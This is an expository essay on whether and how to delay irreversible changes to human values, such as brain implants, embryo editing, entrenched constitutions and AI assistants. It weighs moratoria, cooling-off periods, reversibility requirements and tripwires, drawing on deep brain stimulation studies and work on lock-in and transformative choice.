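# Delaying Irreversible Changes to Human Values: Cooling-Off Periods, Reversibility Requirements and Tripwires

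## What counts as a value-affecting change, and what it means to delay one

Some technologies and institutions could permanently change how people form their values. Candidates include brain implants, drugs or devices meant to improve character, edits to the DNA that children inherit, political systems built to last indefinitely, and long reliance on AI assistants. Philosophers, bioethicists and scientific societies have proposed delaying such changes by suspending a whole technology for years, making a person wait between requesting a change and getting it, or allowing a change only if it can be reversed. Other writers think it is a mistake to wait.

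Suppose a clinic offers a woman called Ruth a hypothetical implant that would make her permanently more trusting. The implant could change what she does, so that she lends her car to a neighbour she used to refuse. A good insurance policy might have the same effect without changing her opinion of the neighbour. The implant could also change what she values, so that she now thinks it matters to give strangers the benefit of the doubt and feels a little ashamed of her old self. Or it could change how she comes to value things. Before the operation, being swindled would have made her reconsider how far to trust people. If the implant removes that reaction, even ten swindles in a row won't change her outlook.

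The nearest real case is stranger and less serious. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a Dutch patient who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward, and his symptoms eased. About half a year later he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and became a devoted Johnny Cash fan, after decades of listening to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

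A taste in music falls well short of a value, but Mr. B. also never tired of the songs, though he played almost nothing else for years. Mantione and colleagues found this as remarkable as the new taste. Repetition normally weakens a preference. In Mr. B. it seems to have stopped doing so, which is a small change in how he formed preferences as well as in what he preferred. He is only one patient, and his doctors also considered a more ordinary explanation, that he felt more confident after the surgery and had found music that suited his confidence.

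### Values and how people form them

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The last two layers change more slowly, and they are the ones that matter for arguments about delay. A value is a fairly lasting standard that someone uses to judge what is important and which of her own wants to act on. Ruth's conviction that people deserve a fair hearing is a value in this sense, but her wish for a coffee isn't.

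Value formation is how someone acquires, keeps and revises such standards. Much of it involves no deliberation. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people rate an option more highly once they have chosen it, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand, and that they stick with failing projects because they have already invested so much in them. People also pick up goals by doing things alongside others, with whatever tools are available.

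A value-affecting change is one that alters how people form, keep or revise their values, and not only what they value now. The name is slightly misleading, because a sermon that converts someone affects her values but doesn't qualify if a good argument could later change her mind back. The boundary is also blurry, since a new value influences which arguments someone finds persuasive. A convert who ends up reading only approved books has crossed it at some point, but it would be hard to say when.

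### What is supposed to be new

Values can also change without an implant. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new school textbooks province by province. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this staggered timing to isolate the new curriculum's effect on students' politics. Students who had studied it viewed China's governance more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on their behaviour was mixed, so in ordinary life, as in Ruth's case, attitudes can change without behaviour clearly following.

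Persuasion also changes people's values, often with general approval. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education and campaigns against smoking, in which institutions deliberately try to change what people want and regard this as part of their job.

Ageing also affects values. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which covers ages 18 to 75, older people gave more weight to conservation (psychologists' term for security, tradition and conformity) and less to openness to change. Some of that gap may reflect generation rather than age, because people born in different decades lived through different events. A survey at one point in time cannot separate the two, a problem that *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* takes up. That paper also lists wars, economic crises, marriage, parenthood and retirement among the possible causes of value change in adults.

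So anyone who wants to delay the new cases has to explain how they differ from a school or a midlife crisis. The usual answer is some mixture of precision, permanence, scale and heritability. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a broad version of it in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI. He thinks people will probably become able to choose exactly which beliefs and preferences they and their children have. A religious zealot could make his own certainty unshakeable. Until now death has limited how long values last, because each generation departs somewhat from its parents' values. Very long lives would weaken that limit, and so would children designed to agree with their parents. MacAskill isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it likely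 enough to be worth preparing for.

Present technology is far from that picture. Nobody chose to make Mr. B. like Johnny Cash, and the effect lasted only as long as the battery. Changing values on a large scale is not new, as the Chinese textbooks show. Heritability is the feature that schooling and persuasion plainly lack, because children do not biologically inherit what their parents were taught. The other differences are ones of degree, and the claim that they will become enormous rests on forecasts.

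### Five kinds of change

Deep brain stimulation, the treatment Mr. B. had, offers some of the best evidence on how brain technologies affect character. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of 36 papers, found that reports of altered personality were much more common than reports of altered preferences, which came from only two papers. Studies that measured personal changes have had mixed results. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, relatives of 40 patients rated them as less inclined to think ahead when asked three months after surgery. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked patients before surgery which three characteristics they most feared losing, then followed 49 of them for a year. On average, the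 patients displayed those characteristics more after surgery, according to both them and their caregivers. Four patients reported a meaningful drop in at least one characteristic, and 23 reported a meaningful rise. The study had no comparison group without surgery, so relief or hope may explain part of the improvement. The two studies' findings are compatible, because someone can plan less carefully and still be as kind and funny as before.

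Enhancement overlaps with this because it is defined by its purpose rather than its means. An intervention counts as enhancement when it aims to improve a capacity beyond what treating an illness requires, and moral enhancement aims at capacities such as empathy or trust. A widely cited study by Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed to reproduce the result by 2015, and that a large replication in 2020, which the original study's senior author had helped to set up, did not support the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust. Ruth's clinic could not currently use oxytocin to offer her even a temporary version of the implant's effect.

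Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that the children who develop from them carry the alteration and can pass it on. Genes can influence trust. People with Williams syndrome lack about 26 to 28 genes on chromosome 7, and Haas and Smith (2015), in *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome*, describe how they approach strangers more readily than other people do and judge faces more trustworthy. But the syndrome also brings mild to moderate intellectual disability, and *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* notes that people who have it are readier to approach untrustworthy faces too, which puts them in danger. The mechanism is also unsettled, so a parent who wanted a more trusting child would not know what to edit. Haas and Smith knew of no evidence that the missing genes act directly on oxytocin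 or on vasopressin, a related hormone, and they proposed an indirect route based on data from eight children with the syndrome and nine without.

Entrenched institutions can shape values without altering anyone's brain. An institution is entrenched when later generations cannot change it or would find it prohibitively difficult to do so. If it also controls schools, speech and succession to office, it determines which values young people ever encounter. The extreme case is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Writing for Forethought, MacAskill describes how this could be done. The rulers would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it the power to do so. They would store copies in many places so that it is hard to destroy. As later AIs learn and change, the original would check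 whether they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to give the final answer to every question about the American constitution.

Influence from AI assistants works more slowly, through thousands of conversations that nobody thinks of as an intervention. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. They worry more about the opposite effect. Because an assistant learns a user's values from past behaviour, a user who relies on it heavily may drift back towards values she would otherwise have left behind. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor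 prevent legitimate ones, where a legitimate change is roughly one that respects a person's capacity to judge and revise what she values. Plenty of influence is harmless on this view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, does not count it as distortion when a model helps someone articulate values she already held, or corrects a factual mistake that one of her values depended on.

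### Instruments of delay

The proposed instruments would each treat Ruth's implant differently. A ban would forbid it for good, so strictly speaking it isn't a delay. A moratorium would stop every clinic from fitting such implants for, say, ten years, or until trials had met stated conditions. A cooling-off period would let Ruth have hers three months after she asked, if she still wanted it. A reversibility requirement would let her have it tomorrow if the clinic kept a workable way to undo the effect. A tripwire would let clinics go ahead until some measurement, perhaps the share of patients who fall for an obvious fraud, crossed a threshold fixed in advance. The operations would then pause.

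| Instrument | What starts it | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A law or treaty against the change | Only repeal | Legislatures or treaty members |
| Moratorium | A decision to suspend a whole class of actions | A date, or conditions stated at the outset | Governments, or a profession that restrains itself |
| Cooling-off period | A request for one change, or approval of it | The end of a fixed wait | A rule sets the wait; the person or body concerned then confirms or withdraws |
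| Reversibility requirement | A proposal to make the change | No fixed end: the way back must stay available | A regulator judges whether the way back works |
| Tripwire | A measurement that crosses a preset threshold | A review, or conditions set along with the threshold | Those who set the threshold and those who take the measurement |

These instruments guard against different mistakes. A three-month wait may stop Ruth from acting on a decision she made in a bad week, but in that time she will learn little about the implant's effects after twenty years. A moratorium can produce that knowledge if someone does the research while it lasts. A tripwire depends on accurate measurement, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a population can still revise its values.

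These instruments can also be combined. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests restrictions on the use of space resources that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, which amounts to a tripwire that triggers a ban or a moratorium. He also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless lawmakers renew them, a clause that would turn a ban into a moratorium. He says he hasn't vetted these ideas deeply, and he expects many of the essay's proposals to prove misguided or even harmful.

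Few people favour or oppose all delays, partly because they have such different delays in mind. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord argue for delay on the largest scale. As the EA Forum's *Long reflection* summarises their view, once humanity is safe from extinction, it should spend a very long time working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible with the universe's resources. Gene-therapy societies made a far narrower request in 2025, for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, and some neuroethicists (specialists in the ethics of intervening in the brain) want safeguards for individual patients. The economist Robin Hanson has called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea". Advocates of urgent moral enhancement oppose a different delay, because they want some changes to human motives to come sooner.

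## What makes a change irreversible

The case for making Ruth wait rests largely on the change being permanent. Suppose the clinic brings out a new version of her implant with an off switch. She could try it for a month and switch it off if she dislikes being more trusting. That seems like a good reason to let her go ahead, but how good depends on what the switch would restore and whether Ruth would still want to use it.

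### Temporary and controllable changes

In *No going back?*, the philosopher Jonathan Pugh (2019) distinguishes two senses in which people call a change reversible. The first, which he calls reversibility *simpliciter*, means only that the change is temporary, so the earlier state can still return. A permanent change lacks this kind of reversibility. The second, which he calls "full-blooded" reversibility, also requires that someone has some control over whether and when the change ends.

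In a blog post, Pugh gives the common cold as an example of a change that is reversible only in the weaker sense. He imagines someone in bed with a headache and a temperature, whose friend tells him not to worry because the effects are entirely reversible. The patient might reasonably ask for somebody to reverse them now, but nobody can, because he has to wait for his immune system to deal with the cold.

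Pugh sets aside the permanence of the past. If Ruth switches her implant off after a year, she will still have lived that year as a more trusting person, and she may have lent money she never gets back. No treatment is reversible if reversing it means erasing what has already happened. It is more useful to ask whether her present state can change in future.

On this account, a procedure can be more or less reversible, even though each of its effects is either permanent or not. Ruth's new implant might leave her with a scar for life, headaches that fade on their own after a few weeks, and a trusting disposition that lasts only while the current is on. How reversible the operation is depends on how many of its effects can be undone and how much each one matters.

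### What ends when the current ends

Ethicists have debated how these distinctions apply to deep brain stimulation, the treatment that gave Mr. B. his taste for Johnny Cash. A battery-powered generator in the chest or abdomen sends pulses to electrodes in the brain. In lesioning, the older alternative, the surgeon destroys a small area of brain tissue. When Pugh wrote, nobody had published a trial comparing the two for psychiatric disorders, so much of the argument for preferring stimulation depended on the claim that it is reversible.

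Some effects of deep brain stimulation clearly depend on the current. *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters* reports that within half an hour of doctors switching stimulation back on in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, obsessions had fallen by 51% on average and the need to perform compulsions by 55%. In *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues (2021) switched off the stimulators of 12 people with a disorder that twists the neck, who had used them for 2.8 years on average. Symptoms were 67% milder than before surgery with the current on, 27% milder shortly after it went off, and 4% milder two days later, a difference too small to detect. One patient got so much worse that the researchers switched the device back on within ten minutes. The examiner knew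 when the current was off, which may have biased the ratings, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large an effect.

Other effects seem to persist after stimulation stops. In *Shaping reversibility?* (2011), Ruge, Cif and colleagues studied ten people with an inherited form of dystonia (a family of disorders involving involuntary muscle contractions) who had received stimulation for at least four and a half years. After two days without it they were, on average, no worse, though they varied a good deal. Ruge and colleagues suggest that years of stimulation had reorganised the brain's movement system. The type of dystonia or the length of treatment may explain why these patients fared so differently from the Finnish ones, but Honkanen and colleagues found no link in their own small group between length of treatment and how much symptoms worsened.

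Some tests have lasted much longer than two days. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five patients who kept their improvement after stimulation stopped, with a median follow-up of 18 months. In *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia*, Wolf, Blahak and colleagues (2021) describe a young man whose stimulator battery ran out after about six and a half years. Nobody noticed for five weeks because he was no worse. Two and a half years later he had improved further. About four years after the battery died, his symptoms worsened slightly, and a new generator quickly reversed this. If the earlier stimulation caused the lasting benefit, that benefit was rather like Pugh's cold, since it began to fade at a time nobody had chosen.

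These are all disorders of movement, and the psychiatric evidence is thinner. In *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Maatoug, Valero-Cabré and colleagues (2020) describe a man whose score on a 40-point symptom scale fell from 22 to 3 before his doctors discovered that his stimulator's battery was flat. They left it flat, and a year later he scored 7. But they couldn't tell how long the battery had worked. Maatoug and colleagues think a placebo effect may have contributed, and could not rule out spontaneous recovery. His case provides little evidence on whether stimulation can permanently alter a person's character.

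Animal research suggests that the answer may differ by brain region. In *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation*, animals with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, the region that Mr. B.'s surgeons targeted, showed altered brain metabolism whether or not they had ever received current, so the electrodes themselves were presumably responsible. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus caused changes in molecules involved in neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to rewire itself, and those changes were still present a month after the current stopped.

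Switching a device off may also leave a person in a worse state than the one they started in. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a German guideline on Parkinson's disease, describes a potentially life-threatening reaction when a stimulator fails after long use, with fever and a sudden loss of movement that adjusting the patient's medication does not relieve. The reaction is rare. Among the 210 patients in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, 28 had a battery shut down and three needed intensive care. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, which draws on interviews with 18 patients, some whom the treatment had not helped felt worse with the device off than they had before surgery, and the feeling did not seem to pass. Being able to switch her device off therefore does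 not guarantee that Ruth could return to her earlier state.

### How much the permanent effects matter

The best-known objection to calling deep brain stimulation reversible is that just inserting the electrodes can permanently destroy brain tissue. Stahl, Cabrera and Gibb (2017) make this point in *Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?* and conclude that stimulation is not fully reversible. They also argue that psychiatric stimulation is a form of psychosurgery, a category that includes the lobotomies of the 1940s, and that regulators should apply to it the concerns that led them to restrict the older operations.

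Pugh accepts that stimulation has lasting effects but doesn't think it follows that stimulation is as serious as lesioning. Minor surgery leaves a permanent scar and an amputation leaves a permanent loss, but nobody thinks that makes them equally serious. Critics would have to show that the lasting effects of stimulation should matter to patients as much as those of lesioning, and he thinks Stahl and colleagues never try to. Many people with movement disorders have had electrodes implanted, with little sign that the tissue damage makes their lives worse. Pugh grants that this is only a partial answer, because the long-term data are missing. The reorganisation that Ruge and colleagues suspected is beneficial, and it arises only after years in which the patient could have got used to the treatment or stopped it.

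His positive argument is more about choice than about welfare. An off switch can help or hurt a patient's welfare, since a temporary harm is better than a permanent one, but a permanent cure is better than one that needs a working device for life. Stimulation also lets the patient decide again. She may accept the risk of a side effect beforehand, find it intolerable once she has it, and have the device switched off. Some treatments also change people so deeply that they can't know in advance what life afterwards will be like, and stimulation lets them find out without committing themselves for good.

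This seems right as a comparison with lesioning, but it is less reassuring about changes in values. Pugh counts it in stimulation's favour that patients have years to get used to a lasting effect. If the effect is on their values, however, getting used to it may be the problem. His argument from choice also assumes that the patient can still judge what the treatment has done to her, but patients may judge differently when the stimulation is on than when it is off.

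### Lock-in

Full reversibility is harder to apply to a society, because someone has to decide whose control counts. A dictator may be able to end his regime whenever he likes, even if his subjects can't.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in through probabilities. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still at all likely. Suppose ten political systems each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing in the long run, and a war leaves only two with any real chance. The war was a lock-in event, even though neither of the two has prevailed yet. The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course.

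Finnveden and colleagues also define global value lock-in. It happens when powerful actors might previously have adopted many different values, but from then on they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

Toby Ord earlier defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires specifying who has which options, which is difficult when someone has created the beings in question to dislike certain changes. MacAskill makes a related objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave excludes societies whose rulers could change course but never do, and he regards these as some of the central cases. For example, if a ruler could abolish his secret police but is certain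 not to, his society is locked in as far as everyone else is concerned.

The drawback of this definition is its vagueness. MacAskill admits that no clear line separates lock-in from other events with lasting effects, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". The definition applies whether the result is good or bad. Finnveden and colleagues, for example, think it might be good to make some basic human rights secure for a very long time.

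### Losing the wish to go back

A change in a person's values can also remove their desire to reverse it, so that they could go back but no longer want to. A broken leg doesn't have this effect, because the person still wants to walk and so wants the leg mended.

At present, people can change their own preferences only clumsily, by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs, and changing their beliefs at will is even harder. MacAskill expects people to gain far more precise control, which he calls strong self-modification. This is easiest to imagine for digital people, minds that run as software, because anyone who understood their code well enough could edit it. Better neuroscience might eventually allow similar edits to biological brains. A political extremist could then make his loyalty to his party irrevocable to prove its depth. Ordinary people might respond to social pressure by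 giving themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever views their community condemns.

MacAskill also describes a choice that involves no lock. Someone gives himself a preference to obey a favourite religious teacher and to keep having that preference. The technique that installed the preference could remove it the next day, but he would decide whether to remove it based on his current preferences, which include keeping it. An unshakeable belief can have the same effect without an added preference to keep it. A man who is certain that his religion is true will expect losing that certainty to leave him open to error, so he has no reason to want to lose it.

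A change isn't objectionable merely because the people it affects don't want to reverse it. If it were, the most successful changes would be the most objectionable. Hardly anyone who has learned to read wishes they hadn't, but that doesn't make literacy a trap. Most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children because they love them, much as a disciple's obedience leads him to reject anything that would make him less obedient.

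One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if things went badly. Suppose the teacher turns out to be a fraud who empties his followers' bank accounts. A contented follower would have second thoughts, but MacAskill's disciple, if his preference is strong enough, would go on obeying, so his satisfaction today is no evidence that he chose well. Likewise, Ruth's refusal to switch off the implant gives her friends some evidence about how her life is going only if she could still reconsider after being swindled, since without that ability she would refuse however badly it went.

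The test is imperfect, because a parent's love may also survive almost anything, and few people think worse of it for that. But it separates two cases that Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge their definition of lock-in treats alike. One is a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess. The other is a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. The thoughtful society would respond to a good new argument, while the rash decision would stay fixed.

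When people lose the wish to reverse a change, the change is irreversible in practice, because the earlier state is unlikely to return. That loss is not necessarily harmful, but it defeats the usual purpose of an off switch, which protects people only if someone is still inclined to notice a mistake.

### Four cases

**An implant with an off switch.** Ruth's second implant does well on Pugh's tests. She or her doctor can turn off the current whenever they choose, which ends its main effect. She might still have some permanent tissue damage, and after several years of use, switching it off might undo less than the clinic promised. One woman's implant locks nothing in for civilisation. The weak point is that she may not want to switch it off, since her greater trust might well extend to the clinic and its device. A flat battery would at least raise the question again, as it repeatedly did for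 Mr. B.

If parents could edit an embryo so that the child grows up more trusting, nobody could later reverse the edit in every cell of her body, and she would have no earlier life as an unedited person to go back to. But her descendants might not carry it. If the edit is on only one of her two copies of the gene, each of her children has an even chance of not inheriting it, and prospective parents might be able to select embryos without it. The change is therefore permanent for her but may be temporary for her family line, and other people would control whether it is removed. The edit can't take away her wish to reverse it, because she had no chance to form one before it was made. MacAskill worries about children designed to agree with their parents. He also sees a political danger, because a regime that could design its citizens to endorse it would not need to watch them.

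**An entrenched constitution.** States have so far tended to be less durable than their founders hoped. Finnveden and colleagues mention Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. People living under an entrenched constitution can often expect it to end through war or revolution, but they can't choose when. Such a constitution becomes lock-in if it makes rival systems very unlikely in the long run, as one enforced by AI might. This could start with a short period of security. MacAskill points out that leaders who are secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and then the forty after that. Lock-in doesn't require citizens to stop wanting to change the constitution, although schooling may weaken that wish.

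When a zealot chooses to make his own belief unshakeable, whether the change is permanent depends on the technique. If the same process can also remove his certainty, the change is temporary and even controllable, although he will never ask for the removal. Otherwise, it lasts until he dies. A mortal zealot with no followers locks in only his own future. According to MacAskill, the long-term danger arises when people who modify themselves in this way will hold power for an extremely long time.

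| Case | Can the earlier state return? | Can people control when? | Is it lock-in? | Does the wish to reverse disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant with an off switch | Mostly; some tissue damage may be permanent | Yes, for effects that stop with the current; less certain after years of use | No | Possibly, if the implant changes how the wearer judges it |
| Edited embryo | Not for the child; possibly for her descendants | Not the child; later parents might | Not for one child; possibly if most parents make similar edits | The child never had it; some edits could stop her forming it |
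| Entrenched constitution | Usually, judging by history | Not the people who live under it, except at prohibitive cost | Only if it makes rival systems very unlikely in the long run | Not necessarily; schooling may weaken it |
| Chosen unshakeable belief | Only if the technique can be undone | In principle, if it can be undone; the believer won't ask | Only if such believers hold power for a very long time | Yes |

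## Whose values should judge a change in values

Suppose an implant has changed Ruth's values. A year after the operation, her sister, who thinks the implant was a terrible idea, asks Ruth whether she regrets it. Ruth says it was the best decision of her life. The old Ruth would have called that year a bad one, partly because she lent money she never got back. Both judgments are sincere, and it isn't obvious which should count.

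The problem comes from four claims:

1. Anyone who assesses a change has to use some set of values to do it.
2. A value-affecting change alters the person's values, or the way she revises them.
3. So her verdict before the change may differ from her verdict afterwards.
4. She has no third set of values, independent of the other two, that could settle the disagreement.

The third claim is only that the verdicts may differ. If the implant gave Ruth daily panic attacks, she would condemn it both before and after the change. The hard cases are those in which a change leads people to approve of it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's worry that someone could choose a drastic enhancement for bad reasons and still be glad of it later because it gave her new standards. Blackford adds that this can happen to a country. A government adopts a policy whose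 results its citizens would have rejected in advance, the policy changes what they care about, and they end up welcoming the results.

The fourth claim is more controversial. If some values are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, they could provide a standard for judging between the two Ruths. Blackford doubts that the idea of such values is coherent. Even someone who accepts it still has to work out which values are correct, and Ruth would have to do that with whatever outlook she had at the time.

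This is a problem for anyone who wants Ruth to wait. Waiting makes sense when it will bring new information, as when a patient puts off surgery until a scan comes back. Some of what she lacks is information, which a delay might supply. But no delay will produce a Ruth who is neither the person before the operation nor the person after it.

### The gap that information can't close

The best-known account of such choices is the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned any other way, as when a person who has never seen colour first sees red. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Paul focuses on experiences that do both, and her main example is having a first child. A couple deciding whether to have a child can't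 know what their attachment to it will be like, and that attachment will change what they want.

In standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, given their preferences. Paul's couple can't do this by imagining each future and comparing them, because they can't imagine parenthood well enough and don't know whether to judge it by their current preferences or those they would have as parents.

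Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. They argue that a choice is rational only if the person has enough relevant information, that nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience in advance, and that some enhancements are transformative. It follows that some decisions to enhance oneself cannot be rational, however careful the person is. To illustrate relevant information, they imagine a game show contestant who has to pick the box with more money in it. She is told that one box is orange and fluffy and the other purple and shiny, but this doesn't help her choose until she learns that the purple box always holds the bigger prize.

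Someone who has never swum doesn't know what swimming feels like, but she can watch swimmers, ask them about it and decide sensibly whether to try it. Lyreskog and McKeown, however, think some moral and cognitive enhancements would leave a "radically unbridgeable" gap, so that an unenhanced person couldn't conceive of the enhanced life at all. Their argument is about whether choosing enhancement is rational by the person's own standards, and they accept that an enhancement might still be good for society.

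If they are right, the argument supports delay less than it seems to. If no information can close the gap, waiting ten years won't narrow it unless somebody has the experience in the meantime. The argument doesn't favour refusing either, because if Ruth can't compare a life with the implant to a life without it, she has no better grounds for turning it down than for accepting it.

Her gap is also probably not so wide, since she knows trusting people and may have been more trusting herself as a child. The argument applies better to capacities no human has ever had.

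### Three ways across

One approach is to ask people with relevant experience. *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (Tubig and Klein, 2024) draws on interviews with people who were at risk of dementia and had a parent, sibling or child living with it. The interviewees watched short videos about hypothetical brain devices, some of which would improve memory or the ability to find words. They could usually discuss the ethics of enhancement in general, but some found it hard to imagine being enhanced themselves. Tubig and Klein first took this for a flaw in their method, but now think it may be a sign that enhancement is transformative. They still consider the testimony relevant, because people who have watched a relative's mind fail know something about the value of thinking and remembering.

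That testimony is about losing a capacity. No one can testify about gaining one until someone has gained it. Blackford's main reason for caution about radical enhancement is that it has no role models yet, whereas a student who wants to become a doctor can watch doctors at work and notice how their priorities differ from hers. A moratorium that applied to everyone would also prevent anyone from becoming a role model.

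Even when there are witnesses, how far to trust them depends on what they are reporting. If a hundred people with Ruth's implant report headaches, she should believe them. If they report that life is better when one trusts people, they may be right, but she would expect them to say the same if the implant had only made them easy to please.

Blackford wants people to reach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, pausing to take stock at each step. A trial can give Ruth experience that testimony can't, which is part of Pugh's case for an off switch. The drawback is that each step slightly changes the person who then reviews it, which may not matter after one small step but could after twenty.

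**One approach is to consult people's preferences about their own preferences.** People already want some of their values to change. A teenager expects adulthood to bring new priorities and wants to grow up anyway. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this "aspiration", and Blackford thinks it explains why most transformative choices cause little trouble. If Ruth already wants to be less suspicious, the implant makes a change that her present values favor.

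This works only if she has a fair idea of what she is asking for. It also doesn't help against a zealot who wants his preferences never to change again. People's present openness to change is also limited. Blackford points out that earlier generations might have blocked changes people now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos, if they had foreseen them.

### Giving every self a vote

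In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should weigh the values of her past, present and future selves instead of judging by only one set. She should give each self's values a weight and choose the option that does best on the weighted average.

Suppose Ruth scored her two possible lives out of ten from each point of view. The numbers are invented. The future self differs between the columns because each life would produce a different Ruth. The trusting Ruth scores life with the implant, and a still-wary Ruth scores life without it.

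| Who is scoring | Life with the implant | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Past Ruth | 2 | 6 |
| Present Ruth | 4 | 7 |
| Future Ruth | 9 | 7 |

If she gives 20% of the weight to her past self, 60% to her present self and 20% to her future self, the implant scores 4.6 and going without it scores 6.8, so she should refuse it. If the weights are 10%, 20% and 70%, the implant scores higher, at 7.3 to 6.9. With her past self's weight held at 10%, the implant scores higher whenever her future self's weight is above 62%.

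The method usefully makes the disagreement explicit, but Ruth still has to choose the weights. She would choose them before the operation, with her present values, and the trusting Ruth might choose differently. The scores also need a common scale, so that a nine from one self means the same as a nine from another.

A further difficulty arises only with changes that affect values. A clinic selling implants could raise the future score by making one that left people delighted with whatever happened to them. The more the implant disabled their judgement, the higher it would score. To prevent this, Ruth would have to give less weight to a future self that came about in the wrong way, so she needs an account of which ways are wrong.

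A delay helps with one part of the sum, because the nine is a guess and trials or testimony might show that it should be a six. That evidence won't settle how much her future self ought to count.

### Asking the patient twice

Deep brain stimulation comes closer than anything else in medicine to letting doctors consult two versions of one person. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) distinguishes two ways the stimulation might affect a patient's decisions. It can move her above or below the legal threshold for capacity to decide, or it can leave her able to decide but change what she chooses.

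Dutch doctors reported a real case of the first kind in 2004. Stimulation relieved a man's Parkinson's disease, but it damaged his ability to make decisions so badly that he had to enter a psychiatric hospital. His doctors switched the device off to discuss his options, which brought back his severe symptoms but left him able to decide. He chose to have it switched on again and to live in the hospital without the capacity to decide. The doctors had a clear reason to follow the choice he made with the device off, because only then did he meet the legal standard for making decisions.

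For the second kind, Meier and D'Sa invent a patient with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer whose stimulator lowers her mood. When the stimulator is on, she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. When it is off, she feels able to face a longer operation that might remove the cancer. She understands her options well both times. Researchers have observed changes in risk aversion among real Parkinson's patients who receive stimulation.

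Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer such patients a cross-check, asking for their decision once with the device on and once with it off. If the answers match, nothing more needs doing. If they differ, the doctor could follow the answer the patient gives in her usual state, the latest answer, or the earliest one. The doctor could also record the patient's reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or revise the treatments on offer until she picks the same one in both states. A patient with legal capacity may refuse the check.

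The two say they can't rank these options without taking sides on what makes a preference authentic. Showing the patient the reasons she gave with and without stimulation would probably give the fullest picture, but if her answers still differ after that, she has no neutral state in which to decide between them. A clinician usually doesn't know her well enough to say which answer is more like her. The answer without stimulation isn't necessarily the real one either, since after years of use the device may have become part of who she is.

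The check can show that a decision depends on the current, but not which decision is authentic. Even matching answers may both reflect the stimulation if years of it have changed the brain in ways that outlast the current, as Ruge and colleagues suspected in their dystonia patients. The off state isn't a neutral baseline either, because the illness returns and affects mood and concentration.

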